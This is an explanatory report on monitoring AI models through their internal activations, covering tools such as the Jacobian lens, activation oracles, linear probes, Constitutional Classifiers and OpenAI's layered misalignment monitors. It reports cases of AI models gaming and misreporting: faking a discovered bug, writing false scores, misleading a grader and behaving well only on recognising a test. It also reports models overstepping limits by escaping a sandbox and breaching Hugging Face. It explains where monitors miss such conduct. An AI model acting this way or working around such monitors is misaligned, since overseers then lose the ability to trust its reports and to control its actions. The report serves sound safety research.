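This happened in the auditing contest. The sparse autoencoder produced features for particular quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, and it didn't reliably improve the auditors' success rate. Auditors had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder in an earlier version of the contest, by Bricken and colleagues, but it was trained on the documents that made the model misbehave, a much easier situation than an operator would normally face. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that earlier attempts to put feature maps to practical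 use, for example in detecting lies, generally did no better than simpler methods.

### Words the model is disposed to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a cheaper way to get words out of an activation. It estimates what an activation would, on average, dispose the model to say now or later. If someone nudges the residual stream at layer ℓ, the vectors at the last layer change too. A table called the Jacobian records how much each entry in the last layer changes for a small nudge to each entry at layer ℓ. The researchers average this table over a thousand prompts, and over the current and later tokens in each:

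$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The right-hand formula is the model's normal prediction formula with $J_\ell h_\ell$ in place of the final vector. This method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a reviewer looks at the highest-scoring tokens. Once the table has been computed, each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer plus the usual conversion into token scores, with no further pass through the network.

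Each token in the vocabulary has a direction at each layer. The J-space consists of the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions. Typically about 25 are active at once, and together they never account for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations, but they have a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then replaced "soccer" with "rugby" in the J-space, the model answered "rugby". They also split representations of whole concepts into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. Swapping the part inside put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the part outside, although the part inside held only 6 or 7 percent of the variance.

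The researchers then applied the lens to transcripts from the Opus 4.6 audit. In one, the model was asked to find a bug in the core of an operating system. When it failed, it decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. The lens's top words included "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" as it wrote "add", before it had written anything about deception. In another transcript, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system that the score measured, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values.

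These are hand-picked examples, but an intervention supported one kind of reading. In the blackmail scenario, the lens gave "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 was reading the prompt. When researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71 percent to 3 percent, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 responses. Some of the model's good behaviour had therefore depended on recognising the test, although it still declined to attempt blackmail in the large majority of cases.

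### What the lens leaves out

A model can use information that never shows up in the lens. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 correctly used the past tense to continue a passage, but "past" didn't appear among the lens's top words anywhere in the passage. When the researchers asked when the events took place, "past" did appear, at positions where the text was the same. The lens seems to pick up information that the model has made available for general use and to miss information that a more automatic process handles. It might therefore also miss misbehaviour that training had made routine.

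The output is also only a list of single tokens, with no grammar. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two separate words that a reviewer has to put together. If the list for the agent with the full disk contained "delete", "only" and "backup", a reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent was about to delete the only backup or delete everything except the backup. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they turn into a prediction of the next token.

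*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment invited by Anthropic, reproduced the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer found that ten prompts of 128 tokens were enough to build a usable lens, which makes it practical even for the largest models. The reviewer expects many false positives and doesn't expect the lens to flag everything important, but would like to use it to suggest hypotheses in audits of Google's Gemini models.

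### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models on a wide range of questions and tested them on tasks unlike those in training. In one test, the target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. Anthropic reports that the oracle could extract the word from the target's activations.

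Training an oracle takes modest compute by the field's standards. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) puts the training time for Qwen3.6-27B at about 36 hours on one high-end chip, with about a million examples. Using an oracle can also take little compute. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment and compares the scores of the two possible next words, which takes one pass and no written answer. It then repeats the question with the options reversed, because an oracle can favour whichever option came last. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reads activations from every layer for up to 2,048 tokens of a transcript before it answers a single question.

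The drawback is that the question can suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether a user's first language is Russian can base its answer on the question alone, whereas the verbalizer in the Opus 4.6 audit mentioned Russian without being asked about it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a confident but unrelated answer that users had chosen a brand name because it was memorable. Their training recipe was minimal, so better oracles may have these problems less often.

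*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training an oracle on activations about a concept could leave it unable to report that concept. An operator who specialised an oracle to catch deleted backups would therefore need to check afterwards that it could still report them.

### Selected cases or live traffic

Anthropic's published uses of these tools are in research and in audits before release. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools in the alignment assessment, according to the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies its release. For Claude Mythos Preview, according to the summary in *White-Box Interpretability*, the company used an activation verbalizer and also ran an automated pipeline that flagged transcripts from reinforcement learning. In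 one training transcript, the model used a macro after being told not to, and set a variable to indicate that it hadn't. The explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader. The later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 includes similar white-box analysis.

Natural language autoencoders take too much compute to run on every activation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and each token takes a forward pass through a model the size of the target. The 50 samples in the evaluation-awareness test come to about 25,000 tokens per transcript. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token session at one layer would take about five million tokens. Anthropic considers the method impractical for long transcripts and for large-scale monitoring during training.

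A service could still explain a few activations from a command that a check using less compute had already flagged. Anthropic's action check already writes out its reasoning at that stage, so one more explanation would not take an unusual amount of compute. The obstacle is reliability, because a single invented motive could be enough to block a harmless command. Auditors trust claims that recur across several tokens, so each command would need several explanations. The blackmail result also shows that the relevant tokens can be hard to find even when the model has written its suspicion down.

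Sparse autoencoders and the J-lens need little enough computation to run on live traffic, but it is much less clear what an automatic check should do with the results. A service can't have a person read a word list for every token, so it would have to pick certain words or features and raise an alarm when they appear. Many obvious choices also appear during harmless conversations. "Fictional" often ranks highly when Sonnet 4.5 plays a character at a user's request, and "unsafe" appears when a user mentions having taken a dangerous dose of a painkiller. Once the operator chooses the words and sets a threshold, the check is a detector for a fixed category, and its false alarms and misses must be measured like any other detector's. Oracles need those measurements too, and their developers haven't published any for live traffic.

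For now, these tools are better suited to investigating incidents afterward than to detecting them as they happen. An operator that runs its own model and keeps the text of a session can feed the text through the model again, recover very nearly the same activations, and examine the tokens around a suspicious command. In a case like PocketOS, this wouldn't have saved the database, but it could have given investigators better evidence than the agent's own explanation.

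## How do the detectors already running on hidden activations work?

The detectors that companies run on live traffic are activation probes, which are far simpler than the tools that put activations into words. A probe multiplies the numbers in an activation by fixed weights, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. Most probes in use detect dangerous content in users' requests or the model's answers. A few are meant to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, but nobody has yet shown that any of them detects a plan.

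### From an activation to an alarm

The simplest kind is a linear probe. For the activation $h_t$ at token t, it computes

$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

The vector w holds one weight for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products. The sigmoid function, σ, turns the resulting score into a number between 0 and 1, which developers treat as the probability that the activation belongs to the category they want to detect.

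Suppose an activation had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe's weights were (1.5, −0.5, 1), with b = −2. The score would be 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.88. This would trigger an alarm if the operator had set the threshold at 0.8, but not at 0.9. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

Developers find the weights from labelled examples. They run harmful and harmless conversations through the model, save the activations, and adjust w and b to reduce the cross-entropy

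$$\text{BCE}(y,p) = -\,y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where y is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. The penalty is small when p is close to the label and grows without limit as p approaches the opposite value. Training changes only the probe and leaves the language model as it was. An even simpler method takes the average activation on harmful examples, subtracts the average on harmless ones, and uses the difference as w. Maar and colleagues made their rhyme-steering vectors by the same kind of subtraction.

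What a probe detects depends on the labelled examples used to train it. For the disk example, a developer might collect sessions in which an agent deleted something the user needed and others in which it deleted rubbish. If backups came up only in the first group, the probe could separate the two groups perfectly by detecting mentions of backups, and it would then raise a false alarm when an agent was making one.

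### One score for a whole conversation

A probe produces a score for every token, but the operator needs one decision about the whole conversation. The obvious solution is to average the scores, and in long conversations it fails. Suppose that harmful tokens score 6, ordinary tokens score −2, and the operator flags anything above 0. A 40-token request with a 20-token harmful passage averages 2, so the probe flags it. If the same passage stands in a 10,000-token document, the average is

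$$\frac{20 \times 6 + 9{,}980 \times (-2)}{10{,}000} = -1.98$$

which is almost the same as the −2 of a completely harmless document.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compare several alternatives. One is a moving average, which updates a running score at each token:

$$E_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}$$

With α = 0.5, the newest token counts as much as everything before it, and the probe reports the highest value that E reaches. Another is an attention probe, which learns a second set of weights, q, that determines how much each token counts. In simplified form, its score is

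$$\sum_t a_t z_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot h_s}}$$

A third takes the single highest score in the text. A fourth averages the scores within a short window that slides along the text, and takes the highest average.

The table shows the results of applying all of these to the invented scores above. The last column is a harmless document in which one stray token scores 6. The attention probe results are based on the assumption that each token scoring 6 counts 150 times as much as an ordinary one.

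| Way of combining scores | 40 tokens with a harmful passage | 10,000 tokens with the same passage | 10,000 harmless tokens with one stray score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | −1.98 | −2.00 |
| Attention | 5.9 | −0.2 | −1.9 |
| Highest moving average | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Highest single score | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Highest average of 10 tokens in a row | 6.0 | 6.0 | −1.2 |

Only the sliding window gives the right answer in all three cases, but it can still fail. A harmful passage of two tokens would average −0.4 within its window and go undetected. A longer document also contains more windows, so harmless text has more chances to cross the threshold.

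Kramár and colleagues ran into these problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes use activations only from the user's prompt, not from the answer. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because harmful requests resemble legitimate security work, which resembles ordinary programming. When the researchers set their thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, since real attacks are rare.

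Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and then tested on harmful requests surrounded by very large amounts of code. The harmless prompts in the long-context test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The averaging probe missed 14 percent of short attacks and 99 percent of long ones, while the attention probe missed 10 and 88 percent. The attention probe's learned weights help, but enough ordinary tokens can still outweigh a short passage, as in the table.

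Taking the highest score caused many false alarms instead. One probe that did this missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82 percent of the harmless long prompts. The linear probe with a moving average missed under 2 percent of the long attacks, but it flagged 14 percent of the harmless long prompts and 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

The design that the researchers selected combines attention with a sliding window. Within each stretch of ten tokens, it computes

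$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token j and $a_j$ is its attention weight, and it then takes the highest $\bar v_t$ in the prompt. Because the division covers only ten tokens, the length of the rest of the prompt no longer dilutes the score. This probe missed 3 percent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless long prompts, although it had never been trained on long prompts. It still missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns, so the new design fixed the problem with length and not every change in conditions.

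Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, with a miss rate of 1.3 percent. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit into the memory of Google's chips, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches automatically for better programs, also found a design that missed only 5 percent of the long attacks after training on short prompts. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and found that the choice of design affected the results far more than the starting point did.

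### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system monitors both the prompt and the model's output. A monitor that covers only the prompt cannot respond to anything the model writes. Anthropic generates training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules allow college chemistry homework, for example, but not the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemicals.

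Anthropic's earlier classifiers checked the request and the answer separately, and testers found ways to exploit this. The newer ones, called exchange classifiers, check each part of the answer together with the request. They run as the model writes, so the service can stop an answer partway through.

Training a probe to do this is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 0.5 throughout that paragraph, since half of the exchanges containing it are labelled "harmful". A service that stopped answers there would be doing so when nothing harmful had been written.

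Cunningham and colleagues change the training in two ways. They first average each score with those of the preceding 15 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

They then weight each position's penalty by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t\ge 16}\lambda_t\,\text{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s\ge 16}e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

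The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. A position with an average score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. In a harmful exchange, the low-scoring opening hardly affects the loss, so the probe can rate that opening harmless without a penalty. In a harmless exchange, any high-scoring stretch dominates the loss and brings a heavy penalty. This suits a system in which one false alarm can stop the whole answer.

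Removing either change let more attacks through, and removing both let the most through. The probe takes activations from every layer at once, so $h_t$ here is one very long list. Versions that used fewer layers also did worse. On live traffic, a moving average replaces the 16-token window so that the software has to store only one number between tokens.

To compare the probe with separate classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work had not gone into the training data. They set each detector to flag 0.1 percent of a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4 percent of the attacks. It nearly matched a classifier that Anthropic made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model, but it was more likely to flag harmless scientific questions.

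### What happens after the first alarm

A probe can afford many false alarms if an alarm only leads to a second check. In the production version of Anthropic's system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

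If the probe's score were 2 and the classifier's −3, the final score would be −0.25, and with a threshold of 0 the answer would continue. The classifier can therefore override the probe's alarm, but only when it is fairly confident. Combining the two works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on attacks agreed less closely than those of two separate language-model classifiers. The researchers chose the weights using the same data they used to measure the improvement, which makes the improvement look slightly larger than it is, though equal weights did nearly as well.

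Anthropic tested the system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which scored live traffic in the background. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges, all of which it would have refused if it had acted alone at that threshold. The second stage dismissed about 99 of every 100 escalations, so the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges for refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four generations of the system, and the last row below is the production version.

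| System | Compute, relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The main advantage of the probe is that it saves computing. The 3.5 percent is a share of the computing that the older safeguards needed. Anthropic estimates that the production system adds roughly 1 percent to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The 87 percent drop in refusals that Anthropic advertises is measured against the original 2025 system, which had a refusal rate of 0.38 percent. The production system refused slightly more than the cascade that came just before it. Its 0.05 percent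 refusal rate covers all live traffic, so some of those refusals may have been correct. The trial does not show how many harmful exchanges got through.

Anthropic tested the safeguards through red-teaming, offering people rewards for getting past them. The testers looked for a single strategy that would make the model answer all eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a serious vulnerability if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. None found a strategy that worked on all eight questions.

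One successful attack is too few to show that the probe made the system harder to beat, because the same number of attempts would have produced one or two at the previous cascade's rate. Experts working outside the reward programme also beat that earlier cascade on all the questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The red-teaming better supports the more modest conclusion that the system with a probe is roughly as hard to beat as its predecessor and needs about an eighth of the computing.

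Google DeepMind's cascade gives the probe more authority. With probe score s and two thresholds, its decision is

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases}\text{harmless} & s \le \tau_1\\ \text{ask a language model} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & s \ge \tau_2\end{cases}$$

The probe clears or refuses an exchange when the case is clear, and the language model handles the rest. Anthropic's probe can also clear an exchange on its own, but it cannot refuse one.

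Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash and having Flash decide about 8 percent of cases. This combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, and sending Flash more cases made the results worse. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much to run as Flash still had a lower error rate than Flash alone. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the cost saving is too large to be in doubt. The researchers say their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed against cyber misuse in versions of Gemini open to users. Their error rates come from test sets, so they are only a rough guide to what those users experience.

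### From dangerous requests to misbehaving agents

None of these detectors would help in the full-disk case, because a request to free some space has nothing to do with weapons or hacking and doesn't reveal which folder the agent will choose. A useful detector would have to pick up what the agent does.

OpenAI has built detectors of both kinds. The activation classifiers that it added with GPT-5.6 detect users who want help with cyber abuse, and they work alongside trained refusals and investigations after the fact. A separate monitoring system covers misalignment, meaning conduct that departs from what the developer intended, such as deception or unauthorised action. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out the internal version of this system in four layers, followed by human response:

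- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI tunes to catch as much as possible at the price of false alarms.
- Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the full history and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. One version looks for security breaches that need a response, and another for behaviour worth studying.
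- Layer 3 handles sensitive work. It compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it decides whether to alert a person.

This is a cascade like the others, but with more stages and a broader target. The probes cover less of the traffic than the diagram suggests. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and all internal use of its coding agent Codex, skip layer 0 and go directly to the reviewing model. It attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which presumably means they would flag too much. The reviewing model checks this traffic at the end of every turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

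Where the probes screen traffic, OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5 percent of what they did not flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* says the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. A random sample is a good way to find out. If the probes passed a million sessions as harmless and 200 of them contained misbehaviour, the sample would contain 50,000 sessions and about 10 of the missed cases. If the reviewing model recognised all 10, OpenAI could multiply by 20 to get the correct total of 200.

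The other 190 or so would still go unreviewed, so the sample measures the gap without closing it. It can also underestimate the gap. If the reviewing model recognised only half of the cases it saw, the estimate would be 100, and misbehaviour that neither layer could detect would not be counted.

OpenAI's main public test of the system is a replay of a real incident. In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had misalignment monitors elsewhere but none on that evaluation, and it expanded them considerably after the incident. When it ran the recorded behaviour through the expanded system, the security team received an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face in the original incident.

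The replay shows that the warning signs were detectable early, and 30 hours is enough time for people to intervene. But OpenAI made the expansion knowing what had happened, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. Because the replay used a recording, it can't show whether agents would have behaved differently if they had noticed a monitor or found one route blocked. It also tested the system as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the activation probes contributed.

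A second case avoids the problem of hindsight. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a training run in September in which a model reached the live internet through a misconfigured DNS service, the system that looks up internet addresses. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. If the run was monitored in the way NDTV Profit describes for advanced reinforcement learning, the alert came from a model reading text, with no activation probe involved. The case would then be evidence for text monitoring rather than for checks on hidden activations.

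It is also unclear how widely the probes are used in customer products. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now monitors its frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings. For GPT-6 Astra's customers, it describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions, but does not specify whether any of them use activations. If this monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a chance to review the action. If the task is running through OpenAI's API, it stops.

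Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, makes stronger claims about detecting conduct from activations. It studied reward hacking in three large open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. It found the internal signal by applying the subtraction method described above to average activations on simple, artificial coding examples. It reports that probes for this signal generalise well beyond their training data, run in real time, and catch cases that language models miss when they read the chain of thought. An operator could use the probes to pause a training run or to find faulty tasks that reward cheating.

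These claims come from a vendor with a commercial interest in this product area. The reported rate of reward hacking is between 50 and 96 percent of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark, so even a detector that flagged every attempt would be right up to 96 percent of the time. Goodfire counts a wide range of behaviour as reward hacking, including reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution word for word. Live traffic at a company using one of these models for ordinary work may contain much less of it, in which case a larger share of the same probe's flags would be false alarms.

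Goodfire supports its interpretation by showing which passages of internet text activate the signal most strongly. One explains how manufacturers might design computers to do well on a speed test but not in normal use. Another describes an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. These passages make it plausible that the signal concerns cheating, but they are discussions of cheating, not instances of it, so the signal might also appear when an honest agent reads a bug report about a test that is easy to cheat.

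### Does any of them detect a plan?

The detectors at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's classifiers for cyber abuse, detect dangerous content, but only if it appears in the request or the answer. They target something narrower than a topic. Anthropic's rules, for example, distinguish homework from weapons chemistry. OpenAI's layer 0 and Goodfire's probes are meant to detect conduct. In the disk example, a conduct probe might detect that the agent was exceeding its instructions, if the agent represented its actions that way.

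A probe for content can sometimes raise an alarm before the model has written anything harmful. Anthropic says that suspicious patterns can appear in Claude's activations before it has formulated a response. These patterns could simply represent the user's request rather than a plan. When a user asks for help with a weapon, the activations will represent that request whether Claude is about to comply or refuse. The alarm is useful in either case, but it doesn't show what Claude was going to do.

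Conduct probes come closer to detecting latent planning, since deception and cheating often begin before the decisive action. But to detect latent planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, a probe would have to respond to a representation that causes the later action and shapes the steps before it. A probe that fires while an agent types false test results may only be detecting the falsification in progress.

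To tell the difference in cases like the disk example, a developer could collect many sessions with different users and folders, cut each one off before the agent names a folder, and ask the probe to predict which agents will delete something important. The activations depend on the text so far, so two sessions with identical text would get identical scores, and the probe could at best estimate how likely a deletion was. It would add to a text monitor only if it predicted deletions better than a language model that read the same text. The developer would then suppress the pattern that the probe responds to and check whether deletions became rarer.

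Goodfire claims that its probes catch what chain-of-thought monitors miss. If so, the activations contain usable information that those monitors did not get from the text. That would not show that the information was there before the cheating began.

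## How reliable are the alarms at a rate a service can afford?

Activation probes are reliable enough to choose which cases a second check should examine, but the published evidence doesn't support relying on one alone. Harmful requests are rare, so a service has to keep false alarms to a tiny share of its traffic. At strict settings, many tested probes miss a large part of what they are meant to catch. Papers usually report a score for how well a probe ranks cases, which doesn't show how much it would miss at those settings.

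### Ranking cases and raising alarms

That score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the false positive rate, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

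Here $S^+$ is the score of the harmful case and $S^-$ the score of the harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

An alarm can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose that 5 percent of harmless cases score above every harmful case, and the other 95 percent score below every harmful case. The AUROC is then 0.95. But an operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1 percent has to set the threshold among those top-scoring harmless cases, so the alarm would miss every harmful case.

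Even a detector that works well at a strict threshold will raise mostly false alarms if harmful cases are rare enough. If a share π of requests is harmful, and the detector catches a share d of those and has a false positive rate f, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a service handles a million requests, of which ten are harmful, and its detector catches 90 percent of harmful requests with a false positive rate of 0.05 percent. It will raise 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the alarms are true. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to be about nine in a million.

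A rate of 0.05 percent is realistic for a complete system like the one that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

In a cascade, where a second stage checks each alarm, 509 alarms are manageable even though 500 of them are false. If the second stage dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms and kept 90 percent of the true ones, about 5 false alarms and 8 true ones would remain. The 500 false alarms would be much harder to justify if every alarm blocked a user or woke an engineer.

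### A probe for high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) shows the gap between ranking and alarms. The paper calls an interaction high-stakes if the text indicates that the model's words or actions could lead to significant harm, as with medical or investment advice. The researchers trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples, using activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on six datasets that differed considerably from the training data.

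The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about as good as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught only 43 percent of high-stakes cases, and the best text monitor, a prompted copy of Llama-3.3-70B, caught 55 percent. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the text monitors are reliable enough to use alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

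Half of the cases in the test sets were high-stakes. With 1,000 high-stakes cases and 1,000 others, the probe would raise 430 true alarms and 10 false ones. If only one request in a thousand were high-stakes, a million requests would produce the same 430 true alarms but nearly 10,000 false ones.

The 43 percent may partly reflect labelling errors. GPT-4o labelled the data, and human reviewers agreed with it 86.7 percent of the time, more often than they agreed with each other (77.6 percent). If 2 percent of the cases labelled low-stakes were actually high-stakes, a perfect probe would appear to have a false positive rate of 2 percent. The researchers discarded ambiguous cases to reduce this problem, but measuring a very low false positive rate requires labels with an even lower error rate.

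A probe works much better when it is trained on examples from the setting where it will run. McKenzie and colleagues report that 32 such examples raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, which was better than the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. They also combined a probe with a text monitor, a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model that examined only the 40 percent of cases where the probe was least certain. The combination did about as well as the monitor did when it examined every case.

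A situation can be high-stakes without the agent misbehaving. In the disk example, this probe might flag that important files were at risk, but it could do so just as easily for an agent carefully checking the snapshots folder as for one about to delete it. The probe could still help a service decide which sessions to watch more closely.

### Turning a score into an alarm

To turn a score into an alarm, an operator has to fix a threshold before seeing the cases it will be applied to. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tests whether probes stay useful once the threshold is fixed. It sets thresholds on one group of harmless cases, aiming for false positive rates of at most 5 and 10 percent, and then applies them unchanged to new cases. Both limits are far too loose for a large public service to use without a second check.

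Gao tested the monitor in four settings. One used McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data. In another, the monitor had to predict, before Llama-3.2-3B wrote anything, whether it would refuse a request. The other two involved agents. In AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions, the monitor had to predict whether an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B would carry them out. In ST-WebAgentBench, it had to predict whether a web agent would fail at a task in a customer-management program.

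The table shows results for monitors that combine activations with text.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught / false alarms, 5% limit | Caught / false alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high-stakes input | 0.957 | 64% / 0.7% | 74% / 2.3% |
| A refusal | 0.935 | 72% / 2.4% | 78% / 9.1% |
| An agent obeying a planted instruction | 0.799 | 3% / 0% | 58% / 20% |
| A web agent failing its task | 0.871 | no threshold possible | no threshold possible |

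None of the four met the standard that Gao himself had chosen in advance, which was to catch at least 80 percent at both limits. Catching 72 percent could still be quite useful as a first screen, but the AgentDojo results are much worse.

The AgentDojo monitor used the agent's activations from just after the agent had read the planted instruction and before it acted. Gao ran each case ten times because a system might retry a failed task. One version of the monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts. At the threshold for the 5 percent limit, it raised no false alarms but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once. At the 10 percent limit, it caught 4 of the 38.

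The AUROC compares single attempts, while the alarm depends on a case's highest score across up to ten attempts. Gao's rule, calibrated on 100 harmless cases, set the threshold at the second-highest of those cases' top scores. The harmful attempts usually scored higher than a typical harmless attempt, but none exceeded the threshold.

Other AgentDojo monitors had the opposite problem and raised too many false alarms. Gao had planned to use the activation at the last token of the request as his main measure. At a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10 percent, this monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7 percent), and the combined monitor raised them in 15 (20 percent). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2 percent. The two sets used the same agent and benchmark and differed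 only in the users' tasks, so a threshold set on one group of cases can fail to keep false alarms at the intended rate even on a quite similar group.

A probe with a higher AUROC can also be a worse alarm. In the refusal setting, Gao retrained a monitor to do well at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with false positives limited to 10 percent, it caught 81 percent of refusals, up from 78, with fewer false alarms. He did this after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt at the 5 percent limit made detection much worse, so the experiment doesn't show that this kind of retraining reliably improves alarms.

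### How many examples a threshold needs

Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. More than 5 percent of harmless traffic will exceed it only if all m cases happened to come from the lower-scoring 95 percent. The chance of that is $0.95^m$. To be 95 percent confident of staying within the limit, the operator needs

$$0.95^m \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

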